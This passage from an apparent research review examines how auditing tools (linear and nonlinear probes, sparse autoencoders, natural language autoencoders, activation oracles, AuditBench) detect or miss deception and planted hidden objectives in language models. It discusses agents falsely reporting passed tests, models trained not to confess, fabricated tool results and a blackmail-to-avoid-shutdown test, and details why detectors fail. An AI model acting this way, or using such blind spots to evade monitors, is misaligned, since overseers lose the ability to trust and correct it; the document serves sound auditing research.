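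A curve could also store values that fall between the ones with latents. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In October 2026, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt expressed doubt between two days, the activation usually stayed in the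 direction of one of them and moved closer to the centre.

For weekdays, then, a dictionary with one latent per day would miss little. However, weekdays are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. They also caution that researchers do not yet know how reliably the sensitivity measure identifies separate states.

### Two harmless latents and a false report

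A linear probe can still detect any single day, because a line can separate one point on a circle from the other six. But no line in that plane can separate Monday and Thursday from the other five days. The same problem arises without a circle when a property depends on a combination of two facts.

Suppose a coding agent runs a test and tells the user the result. Let $a = 1$ if the test passed and $b = 1$ if the agent reports success. The report is false when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, a condition called exclusive or (XOR).

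| Test passed ($a$) | Agent reports success ($b$) | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | True |
| 1 | 1 | True |
| 0 | 1 | False |
| 1 | 0 | False |

Suppose the model stores $a$ and $b$ along two directions, the dictionary has an accurate latent for each, and the four cases are equally common. The "passing tests" and "reporting success" latents each fire on half of the true reports and half of the false ones, so the average of $(a, b)$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$ in both groups. An auditor who compared average latent strengths, as Hoffend did for concealment and confession, would find no difference.

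A linear threshold on $a$ and $b$ cannot separate the groups either. Suppose the score $w_1a + w_2b + c$ were positive for both kinds of false report and zero or negative for both kinds of true report. The two false reports' scores would then have a positive sum, and the two true reports' scores would have a sum of zero or less. But both sums equal $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, so this is impossible. The best threshold therefore gets three of the four cases right, or 75 per cent. A probe trained by ordinary logistic regression would do no better than chance, because the two groups have the same average and its best weights are therefore zero. A probe that can multiply the two values can separate the groups, since $a + b - 2ab$ is 1 for every false report and 0 for every true one.

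Real cases would probably be less balanced, because an agent that misreports its tests is more likely to claim success than failure. If the agent never falsely reports failure, $b - a$ is 1 for false reports and 0 for true ones, so a linear probe separates them perfectly. But the same probe would give a false report of failure a score of −1, ranking it as more honest than a true report.

Something similar may have happened in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. Linear probes trained on other lies scored only 0.13 to 0.14 on Mistral-Small 24B's denials of hazardous knowledge, in which the model claims not to know something it knows. The researchers describe the representation as inverted relative to fabrication. They did not test whether a combination like this one was responsible, and they note differences between the training and test data probably contributed.

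### When models store the combination as a direction

A model can make XOR linear by giving it its own direction. One layer is enough to compute it, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ equals 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. In January 2024, Marks set out to refute the claim that language models do this even for arbitrary pairs of concepts, but the experiments he reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* supported it. One objection had been that a model would not have room for all the possible combinations, because their number grows exponentially with the number of concepts. A possible answer is that the combinations arise by accident. For example, a neuron that responds to two concepts may respond differently to one when the other is present, which leaves a trace of the combination.

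This evidence is more encouraging for probes than for feature searches. A million concepts form about 500 billion pairs, so no dictionary could have a latent for each pair, and representing a faint trace would do little to reduce the SAE's loss. A probe trained on true and false reports could still find the right direction if the signal is strong enough.

A probe trained to detect the XOR of two features may learn one of the features instead. In the toy model in *Compressed Computation* (2025), the weights needed to read the XOR were about 2.4 times as large overall as those needed to read a single feature. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so the probe will tend to learn the single feature if that also fits the examples. For instance, if every agent in the training set reports failure, "the test passed" and "the report is false" have identical labels. An auditor therefore needs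 training examples that vary both the test result and the agent's report.

### Onion representations

Csordás and colleagues found an encoding that even some nonlinear probes cannot decode. They trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and store their memory in a single vector, to repeat up to nine random symbols. Networks with 512 or more dimensions stored the symbol at each position along its own set of directions. Those with 48 or 64 dimensions used the same directions for every position and distinguished positions by magnitude, which was smaller for later symbols. The researchers call this an onion representation.

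Decimal digits work in a similar way. If the symbols are 3, 5 and 7, the network might store 0.357. No single threshold separates numbers whose second digit is 5 from the rest, because those numbers fall into ten separate intervals. Reading the 5 requires removing the 3 first. The network does the equivalent when it repeats the sequence. It outputs the first symbol, receives that symbol back as input and removes it from memory, which exposes the next one.

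To test this account, the researchers swapped one symbol for another in the stored vector, at the appropriate scale. In networks with 64 dimensions, these edits changed the output as intended 87 per cent of the time, compared with at most 1 per cent for edits that assumed linear storage. A linear probe and a small neural network both failed to read the whole sequence in one step, but probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded.

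This is a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis, but weak evidence about large language models. The code disappeared in larger networks on the same task, and it suits information that a network will read back in order. The researchers did not test transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, but they point out that a language model has to fit a huge number of concepts into relatively few dimensions, which could create the same pressure to compress.

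### Procedures with no stored "deceive" variable

All these codes store the property somewhere, but a model can also mislead without storing any quantity that represents deception. The coding agent might falsely write "all tests passed" because users like to read it, without comparing the sentence with the test result or computing that it is false.

A longer procedure could spread over many tokens and layers. The agent might begin with the tests that passed and later describe a serious failure as a minor issue. Each choice could come from an ordinary preference for good news, but the choices would still mislead the user. A better dictionary could reveal that preference but not a "deceive" variable, because the model doesn't have one. The auditor would have to compare the agent's report with the facts to catch the deception.

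In current models, the signs of deception that probes detect are spread over many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a linear probe and removed the direction it found. They counted 20 directions that encode deception in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in two larger models. Some of these may only track wording that happens to accompany deceptive arguments.

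*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) similarly found different directions for different kinds of refusal, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Pushing activations along any one of them raised the refusal rate by a similar amount. These directions are all linear, so failing to find a single "deceive" direction does not show that the model represents deception nonlinearly.

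### Does acting on a result expose it?

A hidden property may become detectable when the model acts on it. A language model chooses the next token by comparing its final activation with a fixed vector for each possible token. Anything that makes "passed" more likely than "failed" must therefore lie along a direction in that activation, so an auditor could look for it in the last layers.

But this argument only guarantees that the auditor can read the model's choice of word, which is already in the transcript. In the coding example, the last layer has to determine $b$, but it does not have to contain $a$ or a comparison of $a$ and $b$.

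*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) shows that a linear probe's score for a concept and the model's output can depend on different internal components. The researchers identified the components that drove each, then switched them off. When they switched off those that drove only the probe's score, the score collapsed, but the output never changed in three of four settings and changed in 25 per cent of cases in the fourth. When they switched off those that drove only the output, the output changed every time and the probe's score barely moved. Other components affected both the score and the output. One of the models was Llama 3.2 1B, which is far smaller than the models that developers audit before release.

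Hidden information can also be easy to read as a direction in the model's activations without showing up in the words the model is inclined to produce. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that, in models trained to hide a concept, linear probes identified the concept from activations even when it was not accessible through the model's own vocabulary. The probes were trained on activations from 20 such models, four for each of five concepts, so they may partly have recognised traces of the fine-tuning.

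Later layers were not consistently better for detecting lies in *Beyond Liars' Bench* either. When Mistral-Small gave wrong answers in a harmful setting, linear probes trained on other kinds of lies scored 0.64 a fifth of the way through the model and 0.31 two-thirds of the way through. Probes trained on the same kind of lie scored slightly better at the later layer (0.82 compared with 0.75), so the signal was still present there. An auditor should test several layers instead of relying on the last ones.

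### The evidence on deception

No study found so far shows that a large language model stores deception in a nonlinear form, but few have looked for it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026) evaluates eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception, all linear, and linear probes can find only information stored in linear form.

Linear probes have often worked. Boxo and colleagues used them to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments with more than 90 per cent accuracy in some models trained to reason. On models with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did no better than chance. These small models may not represent deception at all, or they may represent it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

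*Beyond Liars' Bench* compares linear probes with a quadratic probe, which can also use products of pairs of activation entries. On Mistral-Small, the quadratic probe scored lower in five of eight comparisons, which covered four kinds of lie at two layers. On Gemma-2-27B, its largest gain was from 0.35 to 0.54, still close to chance. Both probes were trained on other lies, so the results mostly test whether they transfer to lies they weren't trained on.

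The study's upper-bound probes, which were trained and tested on the same kind of lie, are better evidence of how the information is stored. On Mistral-Small, these linear probes scored 1.00 on two of the four kinds, so a nonlinear probe could not have scored higher on those. They scored lower on Gemma for every kind of lie. The researchers did not train a nonlinear probe on the same examples, so nonlinear storage could explain part of the shortfall.

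### Comparing linear and nonlinear probes

An auditor can make this comparison by training a linear probe and a nonlinear probe, either quadratic or a small neural network, on the same activations. For the coding agent, the examples should cover all four rows of the table, including false reports of both failure and success.

The main danger is overfitting. If an activation has 4,096 entries, even a linear probe can almost always fit 1,000 training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. A full quadratic probe adds about 8.4 million products of entries as inputs. The auditor should therefore again score both probes on material not used in training. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) holds out two topics at a time, so that a probe cannot succeed by memorising their vocabulary.

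The auditor can also measure how easily each probe memorises by giving each topic an arbitrary label, training both probes on those labels and testing them on new passages about the same topics. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the arbitrary ones. Suppose the linear probe scores 0.70 on the real labels and 0.55 on the arbitrary ones, while the nonlinear probe scores 0.80 and 0.72. Selectivity is then 0.15 for the linear probe and 0.08 for the nonlinear one, so the nonlinear probe's advantage on the real labels may come from memorising topics. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that linear probes for words and their grammatical forms were sometimes considerably more selective than small neural networks.

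If the nonlinear probe still clearly outperforms the linear probe on unfamiliar topics, the auditor should not treat inactive latents or a low linear score as evidence that the property is absent. The result does not show that the model uses the property, because the probe may be combining the information itself. A quadratic probe could detect false test reports by multiplying $a$ and $b$ even if the agent never compared them. That is enough to catch false reports, but to claim that the agent knows its report is false, the auditor would need to change the relevant activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If both probes fail, the property may be absent, or the model may store it in a form that neither can read, as the small recurrent networks did.

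## Reading activations without a fixed list of features

A feature search needs a latent for the concept, and a probe needs labelled examples of it. Two newer tools need neither, because they use a language model to put the content of an activation into words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes an open-ended description of the activation, and an activation oracle answers the auditor's question about it. Both still miss things, and their mistakes are harder to trace than a latent's failure to fire.

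### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two extra copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation, training makes the following loss small:

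$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|^2.$$

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has not been trained on such input. The first stage of training therefore uses summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and describes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the pair explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

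In the second stage, which needs no summaries, the verbaliser describes an activation and the reconstructor rebuilds it from the description. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error more likely, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. The finished NLAs explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance, which leaves an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4. A faint signal, such as the lying direction in the earlier example, could be entirely in the unexplained part.

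The loss does not require the description to be readable, so the two copies could in principle learn a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The descriptions are useful to an auditor mainly because they can include subjects nobody asked about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, and before any plausible cue in the message. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

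### A second audit of the model with the hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the planted tendency to exploit flaws in reward models. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text, without the synthetic documents. Both tools read the same layer, just before the model's midpoint. The auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original auditing game. To win, the agent had to establish that the audited model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

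Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the NLA and less than 3 per cent with other tools, including the SAE. The SAE pointed agents only to individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, applied the NLA across the response and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases".

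At these win rates, the audit still missed the root cause in at least 85 per cent of runs. The agent could still list odd habits in a failed run, so the report was not necessarily clean, but the NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. The rates are also not comparable with the 13 per cent from the earlier Anthropic study, which used a different auditing model and different tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also widened the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals. That is reasonable for testing what information the model encodes, but it helps any tool that reads internals.

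The NLA's advantage shrank when agents could search training data. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents, did well with text search alone and gained nothing from the NLA. Agents that could search the full training data did worse, apparently because they assumed the problem came from later training and searched there first. The NLA did raise these agents' win rate.

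The verbaliser may have remembered the concept instead of reading it from the activation. It started as a copy of the planted model, so it had already learned from the documents about the invented Oxford paper, and some of its descriptions named that study. This matters if an auditor claims that a particular activation contained the concept, but not if the auditor only wants a lead. There is some evidence against pure recall. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and a verbaliser working from memory should have mentioned reward models whichever layer it read.

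### The wrong layer and too few tokens

The result at the later layer is also a false negative, and an auditor with only that NLA would have had no warning of it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar problem in models that hide a secret word. For six of the words, an NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B revealed the word more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. They then built an NLA that reads layers 8 to 35 at once, which recovered these words more often and did about as well or better on their other tests.

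An NLA audit can also miss things because describing every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 4,000-token response would take about 2 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, which are common in audits. In their study of whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, they described 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test.

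This measure detected suspicion that the model never voiced. It exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. It was 4 per cent on conversations with Anthropic's coding tool, from two transcripts about designing evaluations. But in a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model said it suspected a test.

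The researchers think the sample was too small, because the open statement took up only a small part of a response of several thousand tokens. Suppose the suspicion is readable at 40 tokens out of 4,000. Each random token then has a 1 per cent chance of showing it, and the probability that a sample of 50 misses it is $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. The auditor would need to sample about 300 tokens to reduce that probability to 0.05. But sampling may not explain the whole shortfall, because descriptions of tokens right next to the open statement did not mention a test either.

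Averaging activations over a stretch of text covers more tokens with the same compute. Bazzani and Mossing found that its benefit depends on how widely the signal is spread. The secret words showed up mainly at the start of the model's turn, so wider averages diluted them and recovery fell. In another test, Qwen3-8B was given a broken lookup tool and made up the result without disclosing this. Descriptions of any token in the made-up passage were about equally likely to reveal the fabrication, with phrases such as "mock license records". Averaging improved detection until the window became longer than the passage.

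### Concepts that reconstruction does not reward

An NLA can describe a concept that no dictionary contains, but its loss still favours describing whatever moves activations most. Space in the description is limited, and mentioning a faint signal may reduce the error less than adding another detail about the topic.

Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs throughout training, and all the scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention the method behind a calculation the model did without showing its work, and less useful for dating a passage from an old book. The researchers suggest that details more useful for reconstruction displaced this information. An auditor should therefore not choose between NLAs by how much variance their reconstructions explain.

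The reconstructor's last step includes a learned constant which, like an SAE's constant bias, can supply any signal that is equally strong in every activation, so that signal may never appear in the descriptions. An aim that a model represents all the time might be such a signal if the NLA was trained only on that model's activations.

A description can also be true and informative without earning any reward. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that the best possible loss for a description depends only on the average $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ of the activations that fit it:

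$$\min_{\|\mathbf{u}\|=1} \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{u}\|^2 = 2 - 2\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|.$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The average is zero, so the loss is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero, so the loss stays at 2. Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal that rewards such partial information.

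Further training may not enable a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to find what it previously missed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains NLAs on the difference between the activations of a model with a planted secret word and those of the original model. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised mentions of the secret word from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent. On Gemma-3-12B, mentions rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent, mostly for words that the NLA had occasionally found before this training, and it still missed the words it had almost never found.

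### Invented details

Descriptions often contain false statements. Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model split the descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the source text. The text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims. In one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of an activation from that text was correctly about someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

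The rate somewhat overstates the problem, because a correct claim about the model's plans would also count as unsupported if the text did not state them. The descriptions were also useful, since a language model that saw only the description could pick the real continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time.

Studies disagree about whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat for their Claude NLAs. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Neither result suggests that more training on the same loss would fix the problem.

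Accurate reconstruction of an activation from a description is not evidence that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. In an extreme test reported in the Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA that began its training with implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible.

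Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. He used an NLA's reconstructor to score which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The real description scored higher than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. The test covers one released NLA and treats the original description as true. Because many of the NLA's claims are false, some of these 35 comparisons may have been between two false claims.

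Invented details cause misses as well as false alarms, because the auditor has to discount some claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specifics, and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens are more often true, so they read descriptions with this in mind. In the planted model, though, mentions of reward models were most frequent at a single token, which opens the model's reply. An auditor who strictly required repetition across neighbouring tokens could have dismissed the most important clue. Repetition at the same position across several prompts would be a safer test.

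Training against false claims involves a similar trade-off. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 50 more steps with a reward for claims that a language model could verify. The claims became substantially more accurate, but the NLAs became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had injected into the activations. Using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

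### How activation oracles work

An activation oracle takes an activation and a question, such as whether the model believes a user's claim, and answers in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by further training a copy of the model under study. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one they add an activation $\mathbf{v}$ from the target to the oracle's own activation $\mathbf{g}$, scaled to the same length:

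$$\mathbf{g}' = \mathbf{g} + \|\mathbf{g}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

The scaling discards the length of $\mathbf{v}$, as it does in an NLA, so neither tool can read information stored only in that length.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, it answers questions about instructions that the model received, such as to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Examples of the third kind can be made from any text, while the first two kinds need known answers. Karvonen and colleagues applied oracles to planted models that the oracles had not been trained on. In one demonstration, the oracle named the secret word "tree", which the planted model had learned to hint at but never say.

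An oracle's answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the question shifted scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two prompts by hand for each secret-keeping task and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the secret has no such validation prompts, so they cannot tell which wording works.

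A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" without reading anything relevant. If asked about a hidden goal, it can just as easily guess "no". One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an unrelated explanation about a memorable brand name. Open questions give fewer cues. When asked "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", an oracle reading the difference between a planted model's activations and the original's could identify that the training was about risky financial advice. But open questions make the oracle more like an NLA, and the auditor can no longer check for a particular problem.

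The answers also don't indicate how certain the oracle is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes this problem and cites a test in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree often enough. This reduces invented answers, but it would also discard a correct answer that the oracle gives only occasionally. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in four ways, including better conversational data and activations from more layers. They describe the resulting oracles as much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

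Training an oracle on the suspect model can make the oracle less accurate. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* compares oracles on models that give clues to a secret word. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and only 35 per cent for those trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside these last oracles, so they had received the information but did not report it. They may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout their training but was never the right answer. An auditor should therefore try an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model, if one exists.

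### A comparison on ordinary behaviour

Most successes with these tools come from models with planted behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, compared all three tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses when the function was called with the values 10 and 2. The function's misleading parameter names, "max" and "min", had caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

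Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. It always saw the transcript, and in some conditions it could also use an NLA, an oracle or an SAE up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions on either of the two target models. Replacing Opus with other companies' models did not change this result, nor did optimising the prompts overnight. The tools changed some predictions, but the helpful and misleading changes cancelled out. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

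This task is easier to do from the transcript than an audit would be, because the transcript already shows the behaviour and the predictor only has to explain it. The result is therefore compatible with the tools' successes on the planted model. But when a model misbehaves for reasons no one implanted, an auditor cannot assume these tools will add to a careful reading of the transcript.

### Which of the six conditions still apply

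An auditor can use an NLA without a hypothesis, but needs a question to use an oracle and a search term to search SAE labels. The auditor can also list an SAE's strongest latents without a search term, but only those in its dictionary. Training an SAE requires no labelled data. Training an NLA starts with model-written summaries, and training an oracle requires many questions with known answers, although none of these questions has to concern the behaviour that the auditor fears.

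The methods also differ in how much the auditor has to trust a language model. With an SAE, usually only the labels depend on one, and the auditor can check them against the passages they were based on. With an NLA or an oracle, a language model produces the whole reading. It can leave something out without a record of the omission, or draw an inference that the target model never made. The auditor also cannot trace a sentence in the reading back to a part of the activation.

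The table applies the six conditions for a detection to each tool.

| Condition | Feature search | NLA | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test inputs bring out the computation | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The layer carries it | Needed | Needed, and at a token the auditor samples | Needed, and at a token the auditor samples |
| The dictionary has a latent for it | Needed | Not needed, but the model must be able to put the concept into words | Not needed, but the model must be able to put the concept into words |
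| The latent fires strongly enough | Needed | The description must mention the concept | The answer must report the concept |
| The label leads the auditor to it | Needed | Not needed | The question must lead to it |
| The auditor draws the right conclusion | Needed | Needed, despite invented details | Needed, despite confident guesses |

The third row shows the main gain, which may extend to nonlinear codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an NLA could in principle read information that SAEs and linear probes miss. They also worry that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

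An auditor can measure how often the approach in the fourth row fails by adding a known concept to the activations and counting how many descriptions or answers mention it. Bazzani and Mossing did this with 58 concepts at several strengths. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a direction that represents being tested, and the model's measured awareness of being tested rose on all six of their evaluations. The auditor should include weak additions, since a concept that the model represents naturally may be weaker than an added one.

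The first two conditions apply to all three tools, so clean results from several tools are not independent evidence. Suppose the inputs and the layer are right for 60 per cent of problem models, and in those models each of two tools finds the problem half the time, independently of the other. Each tool alone then detects 30 per cent of problem models. Together they detect $0.6 \times (1 - 0.5^2) = 45$ per cent, compared with $1 - 0.7^2 = 51$ per cent if their misses were independent across all problem models. Adding more tools could never raise detection above 60 per cent, but better test inputs or coverage of more layers could.

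## Measuring how often automated auditors miss planted behaviours

A developer who audits 100 new models and receives 90 clean reports cannot tell how many of the 90 are false negatives, because nobody knows which models have a problem. Researchers therefore measure the miss rate on models they know have a problem. They plant a behaviour in a model, run the auditor without specifying the behaviour, and count how often the auditor fails to find it.

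### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours for *AuditBench*. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular settings. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents sources when a user asks for references on AI safety.

The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. The first was to train the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second was to train it on 40,000 synthetic documents in which evaluators observe the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. A model trained the second way shows the behaviour when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4.

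Many of these models confessed to the behaviour when asked. On the project's blog, Sheshadri and colleagues report confessions on about 9 per cent of test prompts for models trained on conversations and about 51 per cent for those trained on documents. The researchers therefore trained the models against confessing, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate replies that contain no confession. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalises replies that contain one, and it suppressed confessions more. The researchers made one model for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession, for a total of 56 models.

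The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 runs on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set.

The test is generous because it allows the agent ten guesses, and a developer would have to follow up all ten to benefit from the right one. The agent was also told repeatedly that the model had a planted behaviour, and the collection contains no harmless models, so the agent never had to decide whether anything was wrong. In a real audit, it might stop looking earlier and miss more. However, as in the reward-model game, a miss did not necessarily mean that the agent reported no problems.

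### Detection rates by tool and by model

The table gives the share of runs that found the planted behaviour. "Generated prompts" means that a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, ran the target on all of them and returned the results to the agent.

| Tool in addition to chat | Detection rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% | 42.0% |
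| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Continuing a reply the auditor has begun, with generated prompts | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% | 65.0–65.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% | 77.7% |

None of the tools in the table reads latents. Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. The most effective tool only prompted the model to continue pieces of text, and the agent using it still missed the planted behaviour in 42 per cent of runs.

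The training method affected detection as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, with SFT to discourage confession, and in 22.2 per cent of runs on models trained on conversations, with KTO. The best tool reached 86.6 and 82.6 per cent on the two groups trained on documents, so its overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies an average of about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

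Tools that read or alter activations followed a similar pattern. On the easiest group they raised detection from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but on models trained with KTO they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. A developer who tested them only on the easiest group would have concluded that they help.

The rate also depends on which behaviours the researchers chose. With chat alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. A collection with more behaviours like the second would have produced a much higher miss rate. The 896 runs cover only 14 behaviours, so they can't be treated as independent, which would give a margin of error of about ±3 points on the 35.5 per cent. If the detection rates for individual behaviours have a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin of error for behaviours of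 this general kind is about ±18 points, and more runs on the same models would barely reduce it.

### What the SAE result covers

The SAE tool's 50 generic prompts are questions to the model about itself, such as "What question are you hoping I never ask?" None is a request for code, policy advice or references. The agent therefore saw only latents that were active while the model was discussing itself, even if the planted behaviour concerned programming. So the poor result is evidence about a fixed search over a few general questions. An auditor who ran the same dictionary over transcripts in which the model misbehaved might do better.

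The strongest evidence for the tool comes from the planted scepticism about AI regulation, where detection rose from 1 to 8 of 16 runs. If the tool made no difference and the nine successes fell at random among the 32 runs, a split at least this favourable to the tool would occur about 0.8 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because this example was picked from 56 models. This model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, including the cut-off in the SAE filter. The latents about AI governance make a real effect likely, but the gain may not carry over to behaviours not used for tuning. An activation oracle raised detection of the same behaviour to 14 of 16 runs, and two of the tools with generated prompts raised it to 15.

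### When a tool finds evidence and the agent does not use it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigating agent. In one test, a language model saw only the tool's output and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a language model that knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output would help an auditor who didn't know it find it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to improve the agent's results, a pattern the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Hindsight probably explains part of the gap, since relevant evidence is easier to recognise when one knows the answer.

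In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text completion tool, agents never called it. The version with generated prompts reliably revealed some behaviours in document-trained models, but agents writing their own prompts found those behaviours in only about 15 per cent of runs.

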